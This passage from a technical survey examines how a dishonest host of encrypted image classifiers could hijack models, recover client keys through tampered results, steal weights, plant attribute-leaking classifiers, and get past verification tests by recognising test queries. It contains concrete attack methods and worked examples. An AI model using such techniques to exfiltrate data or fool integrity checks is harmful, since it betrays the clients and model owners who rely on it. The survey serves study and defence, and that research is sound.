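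The CAMH paper cites Li and colleagues as an example of outsourced training, but they outsource only prediction. A host that only runs a finished model never gets the access to training that CAMH requires.

*Osmosis Distillation* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of images instead. The attacker publishes a distilled dataset, a small synthetic collection that stands in for a much larger one and cuts the computation needed for training. With 50 images per class, models trained on this dataset reached over 96% accuracy on hidden tasks with ten classes and over 64% on those with 100 classes. Their accuracy on the original task was at most 1.52 percentage points lower than that of models trained on a clean distilled dataset.

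However, the victim models in the main tests trained only on the attacker's dataset. When Shi and colleagues mixed in real images, the hidden task got much worse once real images made up more than 70% of the data. The hijacked CIFAR-10 models also reached only about 68% accuracy on their original task, so a victim has to accept a fairly poor model to get cheap training.

### Attackers who only use the model

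*SnatchML* (Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker may not need to interfere with the training. The attacker collects at least one reference image for each class of its own task and runs them through the model. To classify a new image, it runs that image through the model too and assigns it the class of the reference with the most similar output. Suppose person A's photograph gives the scores 5 and 1, and person B's gives 2 and 4. A new photograph that gives 4 and 1 is closer to A's, so the attacker concludes that it shows A.

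The attacker can compare either the network's final scores or its feature maps, the numbers computed in its inner layers. Ghorbel and colleagues used emotion-recognition networks to identify 40 people who were not in the training data. The two best networks were right on the first guess over 60% of the time, against 2.5% by chance. A network trained only to separate pneumonia from healthy lungs could tell viral from bacterial pneumonia about 78% of the time, against 50% by chance. In both cases the new task is related to the original one, and a network trained to recognise emotions in faces will pick up some of what distinguishes one face from another.

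Hijacking also worked for unrelated tasks. A network trained on ImageNet classified handwritten digits about as well as purpose-built models. But Ghorbel and colleagues also got results from untrained networks with random weights. They suggest that a large network spreads images out while keeping similar ones close together, whatever its weights. If so, an attacker with an unrelated task gains little from the victim's model, because it could generate a random network on its own computer.

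In *Everyone's a little bit racist* (October 2026), Cerreta and Costa describe an attack that alters the queries sent to a model. Their tool, BADAAS, evolves small programs that change the brightness, colour, frequencies or geometry of parts of an image. It tests each program on the victim's model and keeps the ones whose outputs best separate the attacker's two classes. They report turning a digit classifier into a letter recogniser, and a commercial filter for sexual images into a classifier of demographic groups. Both hidden tasks have only two classes, and Cerreta and Costa don't expect a model to handle a second task more complex than its own.

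These attacks need quite different access:

| Attack | During training, the attacker | During prediction, the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Salem and colleagues | Supplies part of the data | Sends disguised images and reads the label |
| He and colleagues | Runs the training | Adds its noise pattern and reads all the scores |
| Shi and colleagues | Supplies the distilled dataset | Sends images for its task and reads the label |
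| Ghorbel and colleagues | Does nothing | Reads all the scores or the feature maps |
| Cerreta and Costa | Does nothing | Sends altered images and reads the scores |

### Defences so far

Denoising images before they reach the model doesn't work well as a defense. Salem and colleagues put a denoising network in front of hijacked CIFAR-10 models. It cut accuracy on the hidden tasks to 11.1% for digits and 18.4% for faces, but accuracy on the original task also fell by around 40 points. In another study, He and colleagues tried four filters against their own attack. The two mild filters changed little, and the two strong ones did more damage to the owner's task than to the attacker's. A denoising network cut accuracy on the owner's traffic-sign task from 90.8% to 35.7%, but accuracy on the hidden house numbers fell only from 91.8% to 69.8%.

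Defences against backdoors don't work against hijacking either. STRIP, one of the best known, blends other images into a query and watches how much the answer varies, because a trigger tends to force the same answer. Hijacking has no trigger, and Shi and colleagues found that STRIP couldn't separate hijacking queries from ordinary ones. They also tried training with differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single image has much influence on the model. It stopped the hijacking only at settings that also ruined the model's performance on its original task.

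Ghorbel and colleagues had more success by making the model smaller, reasoning that spare capacity lets a network learn more than it should. They cut one pneumonia network to a tenth of its width, which lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 points. The rate at which an attacker with access to the scores could identify the type of pneumonia then fell from 76% to 54%, close to chance. For an attacker with the feature maps, it fell only from 79% to 76%. A smaller model therefore helps against outsiders who see only its scores, but much less against whoever runs it.

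Researchers also tried training a network to do badly at one particular hidden task. An emotion recogniser trained this way fell from 94% to 67% at recognising emotions, while their attack on it did slightly better than before.

### What a host could do

The attackers in these papers supply data, train the model, or use it and see its outputs unencrypted. None of them hosts someone else's encrypted model, so most of what follows is inferred from what each attack requires.

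A host that can read the weights doesn't need to poison the training data. Salem and colleagues' attacker does so because it has no other way to change the model, and disguises its images because the owner might look at them. The host could instead continue training its copy of the model on a second task, much as He and colleagues do, or leave that copy unchanged and run a second model alongside it.

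If the images are also unencrypted, the host can use them for its own purposes. Ghorbel and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a company or public authority buys an emotion-recognition model from a trusted vendor and runs it on video from its security cameras. The buyer then uses the same model's feature maps to track members of minorities. An inspector would find nothing wrong with the model or the video, because neither has been altered. Ghorbel and colleagues call this attacker the model's owner, but like a host, it runs a model that someone else trained.

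Encrypting the image removes most of the host's reason to hijack the model. The host can still compare encrypted features with its reference images or run an extra network on the ciphertexts, but only the client can decrypt the answer. The next section covers whether a dishonest host can learn the answer another way.

A server that holds one share of a secret-shared model can't retrain it. Training depends on numbers that neither server can see, and an honest server that has agreed only to run predictions won't help with training. A dishonest server acting alone can only add numbers to weights and scores, which is a very poor way to teach a network a new task.

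When the weights are homomorphically encrypted, the host works alone and has more freedom. But to retrain the model, it would have to run the training on ciphertexts without being able to check the result, and a single encrypted ImageNet prediction already takes minutes on a GPU. Adding its own network beside the hidden one would be much easier, though the host still couldn't read the answers.

Secret sharing could make hijacking easier if the servers also train the model on several owners' data, as in *SecureML*. Salem and colleagues warn that their attack applies wherever an owner collects training data from different parties, and they disguise the images in case someone inspects them. Nobody can inspect secret-shared images, so a dishonest contributor could submit undisguised images of digits labelled as animals, and the other contributors would have no simple way to find out.

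### Models hijacked before they reach the host

For private prediction, the more serious case is a model that somebody hijacked before the owner outsourced it, for example by poisoning the dataset or by acting dishonestly when hired to do the training. The owner then encrypts the hijacked weights or splits them into shares, and honest servers compute with them correctly. Security against malicious servers doesn't help, because the agreed model is already hijacked.

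The hidden task should survive the model's conversion to run on encrypted data. Encrypted networks give nearly the same answers as unencrypted ones, and replacing max pooling or ReLU usually requires retraining, which would hijack the model again if the owner used the same poisoned data. Salem and colleagues did not test this, and a hidden task that relies on faint pixel patterns might lose more accuracy than the original task from the errors of a polynomial activation.

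Encryption also hides the misuse from the people who could stop it. An owner that runs its model on unencrypted data can look at the incoming images. Salem and colleagues admit that their disguised images contain visible, unnatural artefacts, so thousands of odd-looking frog images from one customer might attract attention. In private prediction, neither the host nor the owner sees the images or the answers. They could still count each customer's queries, but any filter would have to run on the encrypted data, which would take extra computation.

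Clients of these schemes usually receive every score, which also helps the attacker. The attack by He and colleagues needs the scores, and so does the version of Ghorbel and colleagues' attack that works from outside. An ordinary online service can return only the label, and so can some private protocols. This seems a sensible precaution for an owner that doesn't know its clients, although the servers in a private protocol then have to find the highest score under encryption, which takes more comparisons.

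### Why would a host bother?

A cloud company has little motive for parasitic computing. It already has plenty of computers, and it could make an owner pay for the company's work by billing for more hours. An outsider would also save very little by getting a small CNN run for free, since one CPU thread can run an unencrypted ResNet-20 on about 1.8 million photographs an hour. Hijacking an encrypted service to do this would cost the owner far more than it saved the attacker.

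Framing the owner is a more plausible motive. Some cloud companies also sell AI products, and a host could damage a competing vendor by making its model appear to recognise faces. If the host could read the weights, it could replace the vendor's model with a hijacked copy and have an accomplice send the queries. The vendor could defend itself by showing that its original file can't recognise faces, provided it can prove which file it handed over. The hash described in the previous section would help with that proof. But the plan is risky for the host, because the vendor could run its original model elsewhere and show that it behaves differently.

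If the host can read the images, its strongest motive for hijacking the model seems to be secretly using the images for a second purpose. For example, a host that has promised to run only a fracture detector could also extract other information about the patients. It could do this with any model, so it would have reason to use the vendor's model only if it needed to look compliant, like the camera operator in Ghorbel and colleagues' example.

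The risk is greater if the owner also rents the host's servers for training. The host then has the access that CAMH needs, and an accomplice can later use the hidden task as an ordinary client. A dishonest employee or an intruder might also be able to carry out the attack. In *(A)iSpy* (2026), the attacker uses compromised middleware, software that sits between other programs in a machine-learning system, to plant a backdoor in an image classifier. The middleware doesn't need information about what the trigger looks like. If an owner trained its model on such a system and then encrypted it, the encryption would protect a model that the attacker had already changed.

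## Can a dishonest host use a changed computation to learn private data?

A host that computes on encrypted images can't read the answers, but it can sometimes get private data from the key holders. This can happen when they react to a bad result, help decrypt the wrong ciphertext, or pass on a score that contains more information than they realise.

### Learning the key from complaints

In the toy encryption scheme from earlier, the client's key is 5, and the client decrypts a pair of numbers by adding the first to 5 times the second. If the host returns the pair (0, 1) instead of a prediction, the client computes 0 + 1×5 and gets its own key. Viand and colleagues describe this trick, which Chenal and Tang used against a real scheme. A client could refuse such an odd-looking pair, but the host could instead return the encrypted squared key, which is part of the evaluation key it holds. The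 client can't tell this apart from an ordinary result without decrypting it.

Clients rarely send decrypted results back to the host, so the trick seldom works directly. But often the host only needs to know whether the client was satisfied with the result. In *vr2FHE*, Chaturvedi, Chakraborty and colleagues recovered full keys this way from TFHE and FHEW, two schemes that encrypt single bits.

Here is a simplified version of their faster attack. The key is now a list of bits, 1, 0 and 1, and a ciphertext is a number with a list of three random numbers, such as 28 with (20, 7, 50). To decrypt it, the client adds to 28 the random numbers whose key bit is 1, and gets 28 + 20 + 50 = 98, or 34 modulo 64. Numbers near 32 stand for the answer 1 and numbers near 0 for the answer 0, so this is a 1 with a random error of 2. To test a key bit, the host adds 32 to the matching random number:

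| What the host sends | Client's total, modulo 64 | Answer | Key bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 with (20, 7, 50), unchanged | 34 | 1 | |
| 28 with (52, 7, 50) | 2 | 0, wrong | 1 |
| 28 with (20, 39, 50) | 34 | 1, correct | 0 |
| 28 with (20, 7, 18) | 2 | 0, wrong | 1 |

If the client complains or asks for the computation again, the key bit is 1. If it does neither, the bit is 0, so the host learns almost half of the key without causing any errors.

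The other attack changes the first number instead. If adding 13 to the 28 doesn't change the answer but adding 15 flips it, the total must have been 34, so the error was 2. The host then knows that 28 plus the selected random numbers equals exactly 34. Without knowing the error, it would have only an approximate equation, and the security of these schemes depends on such equations being very hard to solve. With enough exact equations, the host can work out the key by ordinary algebra.

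Once the host has the key, it can read every image that the client has encrypted under it, including those it stored months earlier.

Both attacks depend on the client noticing that an answer is wrong. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that a client usually doesn't know the right answer, so it can recognise a wrong one only if the application gives it something to check. Their main example is an encrypted database that returns rows along with a count of them. If the two don't match, the client's software automatically runs the query again. They also mention services that charge only for correct results, which gives clients a good reason to report wrong ones.

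With medical images, a radiologist who looks at the same scan may notice a missed fracture. The host can also make the error more obvious by putting so much noise into a ciphertext that the client decrypts an essentially random number. Software that expects scores between −10 and 10 would probably reject a score of 40,000. Viand and colleagues note that FHE applications usually leave little spare room for noise, so unusually large weights may be enough to make decryption fail in this way.

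The host can also control the result the client gets. Viand and colleagues point out that if the host sets the last layer's weights to 0, the result for every image is whatever constant the layer adds. The host could even prove that it computed the layer correctly, because it did so with the weights it chose. A proof of correct computation therefore doesn't stop these attacks unless it also covers the numbers the host put in.

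### Why the usual security guarantee doesn't help

Cryptographers normally prove that FHE schemes are secure against chosen-plaintext attacks (CPA), in which the attacker can encrypt anything it wants but never sees anything decrypted. The stronger CCA1 standard also lets the attacker have ciphertexts of its choice decrypted before it receives the one it has to break. *Key Recovery Attacks Against Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption Schemes* shows that most limited-depth schemes fail this standard, and that an attacker with enough decryptions can recover the private key bit by bit. No homomorphic scheme can meet the strongest standard, CCA2, which also lets the attacker request decryptions of anything except the target after receiving it. This is because the attacker could add 6 to the target under encryption, have the result decrypted, and subtract 6.

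The client's complaints give the host a weak form of decryption, so a CPA proof doesn't cover attacks that use them. In *Attacking FHE-based applications by software fault injections*, Chillotti, Gama and Goubin (2016) argued that a cloud provider would attack the whole application rather than the encryption scheme. Their attacks also reveal one key bit per query, and they get easier as FHE improves. If a scheme becomes ten times faster and its key half as long, the attack becomes twenty times more practical.

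Protocols in which the client helps with the computation have a related problem. *How to Handle Invalid Queries for Malicious-Private Protocols Based on Homomorphic Encryption* (Nuida, 2022) builds on Akavia and Vald's finding that a malicious server can, under certain conditions, recover the client's input even though every message it receives is encrypted.

The attack would be slow and fairly easy for a human client to notice. If a key had 1,000 bits, half of them 1, the host would need about 1,000 tampered predictions and would cause about 500 wrong answers. A hospital would probably change provider long before then. Software that retries after every failure without alerting anyone would be a much better target.

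There are several possible remedies:

- Some encryption schemes do meet the CCA1 standard, but according to Viand and colleagues, many of them rely on cryptographic tools even stronger than FHE or are too slow to use.
- The host can prove that it did the right computation on well-formed inputs, and the client can refuse to decrypt anything without a valid proof. A later section covers these proofs.
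- Chaturvedi and colleagues add a check based on a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that shows whether data has changed. Depending on how the host tampered with the result, the client either repairs it locally or asks for a new computation, and they argue that such a request then reveals nothing useful. Their design is only for TFHE and FHEW.
- A client could also change its key after the first bad result. The host would then learn only which of its tampered results was the first to fail, which amounts to a few bits of the key. The client would have to send new evaluation keys each time, and these are large.

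With secret sharing, the client has no long-lived key to steal because it draws fresh random numbers for every image. If a server tampers with its share and the client complains, the server may learn something about that image, such as how close the scores were, but this doesn't help it read the next one.

### Returning the model instead of the prediction

An owner that encrypts its model under its own key has to help decrypt every result. The host can exploit this by returning something other than a result.

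In the multi-key example, the owner has encrypted the weight 3 as (23, 4) under its key, 11. A finished result has one part that needs no key, one for the client's key, 5, and one for the owner's key. The host can make the encrypted weight look like a finished result by adding an encryption of zero under the client's key, such as (19, 9), which gives the parts 42, 9 and 4. The owner computes 4×11 = 44 and sends it to the client with a little noise, as it does for every prediction. The client computes 42 + 9×5 + 44 = 131, which wraps round to 3, the owner's secret weight.

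*SONNI* (Sperling and Kulkarni, 2025) describes the Silver Platter attack, in which the host puts the model's weights in the encrypted result without having to run the network. The host needs a client to work with, but it could sign up as one itself. The model's owner never sees the decrypted result, so it can't tell the theft from an ordinary prediction. One ciphertext can carry as many weights as it has slots, and the host can repeat the attack until it has the whole model.

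The attack works only if the host holds the complete encrypted model. In a two-server scheme, a dishonest server can give a client its own share of the weights, but that share alone is just random numbers.

The owner could decrypt each result and look at it first, but then it would see the client's private answer. Sperling and Kulkarni add that an output is sometimes enough to reconstruct the input. They propose instead that the owner hide test values among the client's data:

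1. The client encrypts its data, leaves a few slots at zero, and sends the ciphertext to the owner.
2. The owner puts secret test values in the empty slots and shuffles all the slots. It shuffles the model's weights the same way, and gives the test slots random weights of their own.
3. The host computes on all the slots without knowing which ones are tests, and sends the encrypted result to both the client and the owner.
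4. The owner multiplies every slot by a secret random number and partly decrypts this masked version. The client finishes the decryption but sees only masked numbers.
5. The client rounds the numbers in the test slots and sends the owner a hash of them. The owner knows the test values, the test weights and the masks, so it can compute the correct hash itself. If the two differ, it stops.
6. If they match, the owner reveals the random numbers, and the client uses them to recover its prediction.

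The rounding is necessary because CKKS results are slightly inexact, and a tiny difference would change the hash completely. The client sends a hash rather than the numbers because a dishonest owner could direct the client to the slots that hold the real prediction and then read it from the reply.

### How much the test slots protect

Suppose a ciphertext has 1,024 slots and two of them are tests. A host that replaces one value with a stolen weight escapes detection unless it hits a test slot, so it goes undetected 1,022 times out of 1,024. To steal a model of 32,768 weights one at a time, it has to go undetected 32,768 times in a row, which has a probability of 1.51×10⁻²⁸. The chance of getting even half the weights is 1.23×10⁻¹⁴. The two test slots take up 0.2% of the ciphertext's capacity for batching.

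These are calculations rather than measurements. The model has 32,000 parameters, according to Sperling and Kulkarni, and is a single matrix from a system for combining biometric data, far simpler than a CNN. The 0.2% also leaves out the extra multiplications for shuffling and masking, which take time and use up levels.

More importantly, the tiny probability is for stealing the entire model. With two test slots, a host that takes one weight per query would get 511 weights on average before its first failed check, or about 1.6% of this model. Sperling and Kulkarni also calculate what happens if the host takes many weights at once:

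| Test slots out of 1,024 | Chance of stealing 10 weights | 128 weights | 512 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.2% | 51.3% | 3.1% |
| 32 | 72.0% | 1.1% | 7×10⁻¹¹ |
| 512 | 0.09% | about 10⁻⁴³ | about 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

These figures appear to be off by one test slot. If the host replaces half of the 1,024 values, each of four test slots has about a one-half chance of being left unchanged, so the host should succeed about 1 time in 16, or 6%, rather than 3%. Either way, an owner that wants to protect even ten weights has to give up half of every ciphertext.

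Sperling and Kulkarni reply that losing a few weights does little harm, and that a hosting company wouldn't risk its business to get them. The second argument seems reasonable for a large company, but less convincing for an intruder on the host's machines, who has no reputation to lose. Sperling and Kulkarni also admit that a failed check doesn't show who cheated, so a dishonest client could send a wrong hash to get an honest host blacklisted.

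The method also doesn't support computations that rotate the slots, because the owner has shuffled them, so it would currently suit only CNN designs without rotations, like CryptoNets.

The protection for the client also looks weaker than claimed. The proof assumes the hash can't be broken, but a dishonest owner could recover scores without breaking it. It could direct the client to two slots that contain scores, then try every pair of values until one gives the right hash. If rounding leaves 1,000 possible values per slot, that is only a million attempts. The client could insist on many test slots to protect itself, but this would reduce the capacity further.

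### Why key holders can't spot a bad ciphertext

In the technical report *HE-OFT* (October 2026), Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü give a general argument about this kind of theft. In their system, several organisations jointly train the last layer of a classifier. A server holds this layer encrypted and applies it to encrypted queries. Each organisation has a share of the decryption key, and enough of them must cooperate to decrypt an answer.

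A dishonest server could send the clients an encrypted row of the secret layer's weights to decrypt instead of an answer. To prevent the theft, an honest client would have to refuse to help, but it sees only a ciphertext. If it could tell a stolen row from a genuine answer even slightly better than by guessing, it would have broken the encryption, which Kanpak and colleagues assume nobody can do. Since clients must agree to decrypt genuine answers, they will agree just as often to decrypt stolen weights. Kanpak and colleagues conclude that no protocol in which the clients decrypt whatever the server presents can be secure against a malicious server. If there are only four possible answers, the whole layer fits into one ciphertext, so the server can steal it with a single request.

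The argument assumes that the key holders receive only the ciphertext. It does not apply when test slots are used, because the owner also receives a hash that depends on what the ciphertext contains.

Kanpak and colleagues describe two other repairs. The first is to repeat the server's computation and compare the ciphertexts bit by bit. The computation involves no random choices, so the same inputs always give exactly the same ciphertext. The checker needs no decryption key, but it needs the encrypted layer and the encrypted query. Sending these to the organisations adds traffic and reveals who asked the question. The checker also has to repeat every query, since a single unchecked one could leak the whole layer.

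This is slow because answering one query takes 443 to 1,713 seconds on one processor core, or 56 to 255 seconds on a GPU. An owner that hired a host because it lacked computing power couldn't use this method, since the owner would have to do all the same work itself.

The second repair is for the server to prove cryptographically that it evaluated the agreed function. This avoids the extra traffic and doesn't reveal who asked. HE-OFT includes neither repair, and its privacy guarantees depend on an honest server.

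### Hiding a secret in the answer

A host that trained the model can also hide private information in correct answers. Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz (2021) trained image classifiers to do this in *Honest-but-Curious Nets*. The host follows the protocol exactly, so it counts as semi-honest, or "honest-but-curious". The attack works even if the client has full access to the model.

Honesty is the classifier's accuracy on its official task, measured on a set of test images. Curiosity is the share of those images for which someone who sees only the classifier's output can correctly infer a chosen sensitive attribute.

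The simplest way for the host to learn private data is to combine two classifiers. Suppose one does the official task of detecting smiles, giving 1 for a smile and 0 for none, and the other detects a sensitive attribute, giving 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. The host multiplies the first output by 0.8 and the second by 0.2 and adds them. A woman who isn't smiling gets 0, a man who isn't smiling gets 0.2, a smiling woman gets 0.8 and a smiling man gets 1. Anything above 0.5 still means a smile, so the client notices nothing, but the host can read both answers from the sum.

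A client that can inspect the model might notice a second classifier inside it. Malekzadeh and colleagues therefore also trained ordinary networks to hide the attribute in how confident they are:

```
for women:  loss = classification error + uncertainty
for men:    loss = classification error - uncertainty
```

Training minimizes the loss, so the network learns to give highly certain answers for women and less certain ones for men. The host can weight the loss's two terms to favour accuracy or leakage. For example, a smiling woman might get a smile probability of 0.95 and a smiling man 0.75. The entropy, which measures uncertainty, is 0.29 bits for the first output and 0.81 bits for the second, so the host can tell them apart with a simple entropy threshold.

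Another version trains a small second network to read the attribute from the output, and adjusts the classifier to make this easier. This also works for attributes with more than two values, and for raw scores that haven't been converted into probabilities. Malekzadeh and colleagues tested it on CelebA and on UTKFace, which has 23,705 faces labelled by age, gender and race. The table compares ordinary classifiers with ones trained to leak through their raw scores:

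| Dataset | Official task | Hidden attribute | Ordinary honesty | Ordinary curiosity | Leaking honesty | Leaking curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Smiling | Male or not | 92.2% | 68.2% | 92.4% | 97.2% |
| CelebA | Smiling | Heavy makeup | 92.2% | 61.0% | 92.1% | 88.6% |
| CelebA | Smiling | Wavy hair | 92.2% | 57.9% | 92.2% | 76.7% |
| UTKFace | Age, 3 groups | Race, 3 groups | 81.1% | 56.4% | 81.4% | 83.4% |
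| UTKFace | Age, 2 groups | Race, 5 groups | 83.0% | 44.7% | 83.1% | 72.5% |
| UTKFace | Race, 2 groups | Gender | 87.7% | 56.1% | 88.1% | 89.4% |

The leaking classifiers do their official task as well as the ordinary ones, so checking their accuracy wouldn't expose them. The curiosity figures for ordinary classifiers are mostly no better than guessing from how common the attribute is. For example, about two thirds of the people in CelebA are women, so always guessing "woman" would roughly match the 68.2% in the first row.

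Probabilities leak less than raw scores. With age and race each split into three groups, the leaking classifier's curiosity fell from 83.4% to 72.9% when the host saw only probabilities, and its honesty was 80.8%. When the official task has two answers, the two probabilities add up to 1, so the host gets only one useful number. The second network then did no better than chance at reading gender from the race classifier, but the confidence method still reached 83.2%, with honesty of 86.6%.

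### Finding and stopping the leak

Classifiers that leak data tend to give less certain answers, which might let a client detect them. In one test, a leaking classifier's average entropy was 0.63 bits, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary classifier. But the host can train the leaking classifier to give more certain answers. Doing so reduced its entropy to 0.36 bits and lowered its curiosity only from 83.0% to 82.0%. A suspicious client might also try setting the smallest half of the weights to zero, but this didn't reliably remove the leak.

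The leak can also spread to new models. Malekzadeh and colleagues trained smaller networks on unlabeled photographs to imitate the outputs of a leaking smile detector. One of these copies revealed whether the person was male with 91.6% accuracy, compared with 92.7% for the original. An owner that trains its model to imitate someone else's could therefore pass on a leak without knowing it.

One suggestion is that regulators test classifiers on images labelled with sensitive attributes. This is difficult because the tester has to guess which attribute the classifier leaks, and the companies under suspicion often have the best labelled data.

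This works only if the host, or someone working with it, sees the output. In the private prediction schemes described earlier, only the client sees the scores, so the host learns nothing from a leaking classifier unless the client shares them. Clients often have a reason to share them. An insurer that analyses a customer's video for signs of fraud needs the fraud score, even if the analysis runs on encrypted video or on the customer's own phone. A vendor may also ask hospitals to return scores so that it can monitor its product.

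A third-party host that didn't train the model could try something similar by running its own small classifier on the encrypted image and adding a fraction of its output to the encrypted score, as with the backdoor described earlier. Rounding both answers to 0 or 1 first takes a lot of computation under FHE. In a simple artificial test, Malekzadeh and colleagues found that mixing unrounded answers still gave 99% honesty and 95% curiosity, though real images would be harder.

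Later work suggests that ordinary classifiers may leak more than these results imply. For example, Ghorbel and colleagues identified the type of pneumonia from the scores of a network that nobody had trained to leak it, though this was closely related to the network's official task.

Sharing exact scores is also risky if the encryption scheme is CKKS, even when the host hasn't tampered with anything. Each ciphertext contains a random error that stops the host from working out the key when it knows the encrypted number. CKKS leaves that error in the decrypted result, so a client that shares every digit shares the error too, which can let the host work out the key. Kanpak and colleagues attribute this attack to the cryptographers Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio.

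The standard remedy is to add random noise before anyone sees the result. At the usual security level, the proof by Kanpak and colleagues requires this noise to be about 2⁶⁴ times larger than the noise already in the ciphertext. Their software adds only eight times the noise of a fresh encryption, and they say it is an open question whether an attacker could exploit this.

A client that has to report a result can reduce both risks by sending only the label. A yes-or-no label carries one bit, which the official answer already uses, so a classifier could leak a sensitive attribute only by giving some wrong answers. The label also omits the exact digits that the attack on CKKS needs.

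## Can test queries reveal that the model has been changed?

The simplest way to check on a host is to send it an image with a known answer. An owner that keeps a copy of its model can run the same image locally and compare the results. This needs no cryptography and no cooperation from the host. The check fails if the host's change doesn't affect the test image, or if the host recognises the test and answers that query honestly.

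### Images that react to small changes

Suppose a host changes one weight in the toy network from the first section, so that the "no fracture" score multiplies kernel B's pooled output by 4.3 instead of 4. On the original image, this raises the score from 1 to 1.3, still far below the 5 for "fracture", and the label stays the same. An owner can get a better test image by changing two pixels:

```
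original image     test image
3 1 0              2 1 4
2 1 4              2 1 4
0 3 1              0 3 1
```

The pooled values for the test image are 1.75 and 1, so the original network gives 2.5 for "fracture" and 2.25 for "no fracture". With the changed weight, the second score becomes 2.55 and the label changes to "no fracture".

He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, showed how an owner can find such images automatically. The owner starts from an ordinary photograph and adjusts its pixels step by step to make the model's outputs more sensitive to its weights:

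```
find the image v that maximises
  the sum of (change in output / change in weight)²
  over all the outputs and weights
such that
  every pixel stays between 0 and 255
  v stays close to the photograph
```

Making the test image uses the same kind of gradient calculation as planting a backdoor, but it adjusts the image instead of the weights. In the toy example, the changed weight lowers the probability of "fracture" from 98.2% to 97.6% for the original image, but from 56% to 49% for the test image.

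One image can't reveal changes to every weight, because if ReLU sets a neuron's output to zero, changing the weights that multiply this output doesn't affect the model's output for that image. He, Zhang and Lee therefore generate 100 candidate images and pick a few that together activate as many neurons as possible. In one test, ten images activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons.

They then measured how often at least one test image got a different label after various changes to the model:

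| Change to the model | 1 image | 2 images | 3 images | 5 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a face recogniser | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop signs misread as some other sign | 87.7% | 99.97% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Stop signs misread as "100 km/h" | 97.9% | 99.97% | 100% | 100% |
| Weights compressed from 32 to 8 bits | 50.3% | 84.7% | 95.2% | 99.1% |

For comparison, two ordinary photographs detected the first stop-sign change only 10.6% of the time. Compression was the hardest to detect because it barely changes the model's behaviour, but ten test images detected it 99.96% of the time. When the host returned its top three labels instead of one, a single image was enough to detect the change in all four cases. This is a reason to give clients more than a label, although there are good reasons not to, as described in the previous sections.

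A fifth test added random noise to some of the weights. When 1% of the weights were changed, the change was detected in more than 95% of cases, but the model had only one layer.

The search also covered only the weights of the last layer, because all the attacks known at the time changed that layer. It is less clear how well the images would expose a host that edits only an early convolution.

He, Zhang and Lee say that their method never raises a false alarm, because a network always gives the same output for the same input. That doesn't hold for private prediction. The rounding rule for secret shares can be off by one in the last digit, and homomorphic encryption also adds small errors. The top two scores of a good test image are almost equal, so these errors could change its label even on an honest host. The owner would have to discard any test image whose top two scores are closer together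 than the scheme's precision allows.

### Tests that clients can run

Only someone who has the weights can make these images, so a client has to rely on the owner to do the checking. *PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) adds an independent verification server that supplies clients with small sets of test images. A client sends its set to the host and compares the returned labels with the expected ones. Each set is used only once, so the host can't learn the right answers in advance. Anyone can check the host this way, but everyone has to trust the server, and the owner has to give it a copy of the model.

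The server makes the test images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it. The server changes the code until the model gives the rebuilt image a different label, then generates more images around that point. Like the toy test image, these lie close to the boundary between two answers. They differ from the original photograph in things like texture and colour rather than in scattered pixels. The server needs only the model's labels to do this.

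Wang and colleagues tested three backdoor attacks, as well as pruning, which deletes the least important weights to save computation. Five images detected every change. On a pruned CIFAR-10 model, two images detected the change 98% of the time, compared with 84.4% for two of the older sensitive images and less than 10% for ordinary photographs. The 98% is surprisingly high, since they report that one image detects pruning 57% of the time, and two independent images with that rate should reach only about 82%.

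### Hosts that recognise the tests

A dishonest host can keep a copy of the original model and use it whenever it suspects a test. Wang and colleagues' classifier did no better than guessing at separating their test images from ordinary ones. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, did much better with a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. They ran each image through the original model and gave the random forest the model's scores and inner-layer values. For the newer method, they added simple statistics about the pixels.

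If the host knows which method the owner uses, the detector recognises 99.8% of the *VerIDeep* test images and 98.1% of the *PublicCheck* test images, and wrongly flags at most 1% of ordinary images. The host then answers flagged images with the original model and all others with the modified one. The percentages are averages over three architectures, including ResNet-50, and three datasets.

Hoque and colleagues calculated how many images an owner would have to send to have a 95% chance of seeing ten changed labels:

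| Images sent | Label changes, no filter | Label changes, with filter | Images needed with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VerIDeep* | 13.0% | 0.010% | 151,400 |
| *PublicCheck* | 29.4% | 0.38% | 4,082 |
| Ordinary photographs | 7.1% | 7.0% | 221 |

The special images exist to save queries, but against this host they need far more queries than ordinary photographs do.

Even the figures without the filter are lower than the original papers suggest. With a detection rate of 29.4% per image, five images would catch a change at most 82% of the time, rather than 100%. Hoque and colleagues averaged their results across 30 modified models for each network and dataset. The changes ranged from bit flips to fine-tuning, and some were probably milder than those in the earlier tests.

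An owner also doesn't need to find ten changed labels. An unencrypted CNN is deterministic, so one changed label proves that the model was changed. If each image has a 7% chance of a changed label, about 42 ordinary photographs would give a 95% chance of finding one. However, that 7% is an average, and a carefully made backdoor may not change the label of any ordinary photograph.

Sensitive test images are more likely to change label when the model is modified, which also makes them easier for the host to recognise. The host can make a modified copy of the model, run each query through both versions, and flag the query as a likely test if the labels differ. If 29.4% of the test images change label and only 7.1% of ordinary images do, this rule is right about 61% of the time when test and ordinary images count equally. A bigger gap between the two rates makes the test more efficient but also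 easier to spot.

But this explains only part of the result. The *VerIDeep* images have the smallest gap of the five methods that Hoque and colleagues tested, about 6 points, yet they are among the easiest to recognise. This seems to be largely because the search leaves traces in the image. Images that the researchers designed to be harder to recognise changed label only 7.2% of the time, hardly more often than ordinary photographs.

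An owner might do better with a method the host doesn't know. A detector trained on four other methods still recognised 98% of the *VerIDeep* images but only 54.4% of the *PublicCheck* ones. This advantage would probably not last, since the host can retrain its detector once it learns about the method.

Encryption gives the owner a more durable advantage, because the detector needs the image or the values the model computes from it, and a host running a private prediction scheme sees neither. The owner can sign up as an ordinary client and send encrypted test images from time to time.

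The host may still learn something from the account or the timing of the queries, which the detectors in this study ignored. Under FHE, it could also run a detector on the encrypted image and use the encrypted result to choose between the two models' answers, without learning which one it chose. This requires running both models on every image, so it would not help a host that wants to save money, but it might help one that wants to hide a backdoor.

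### Mixing tests with real images
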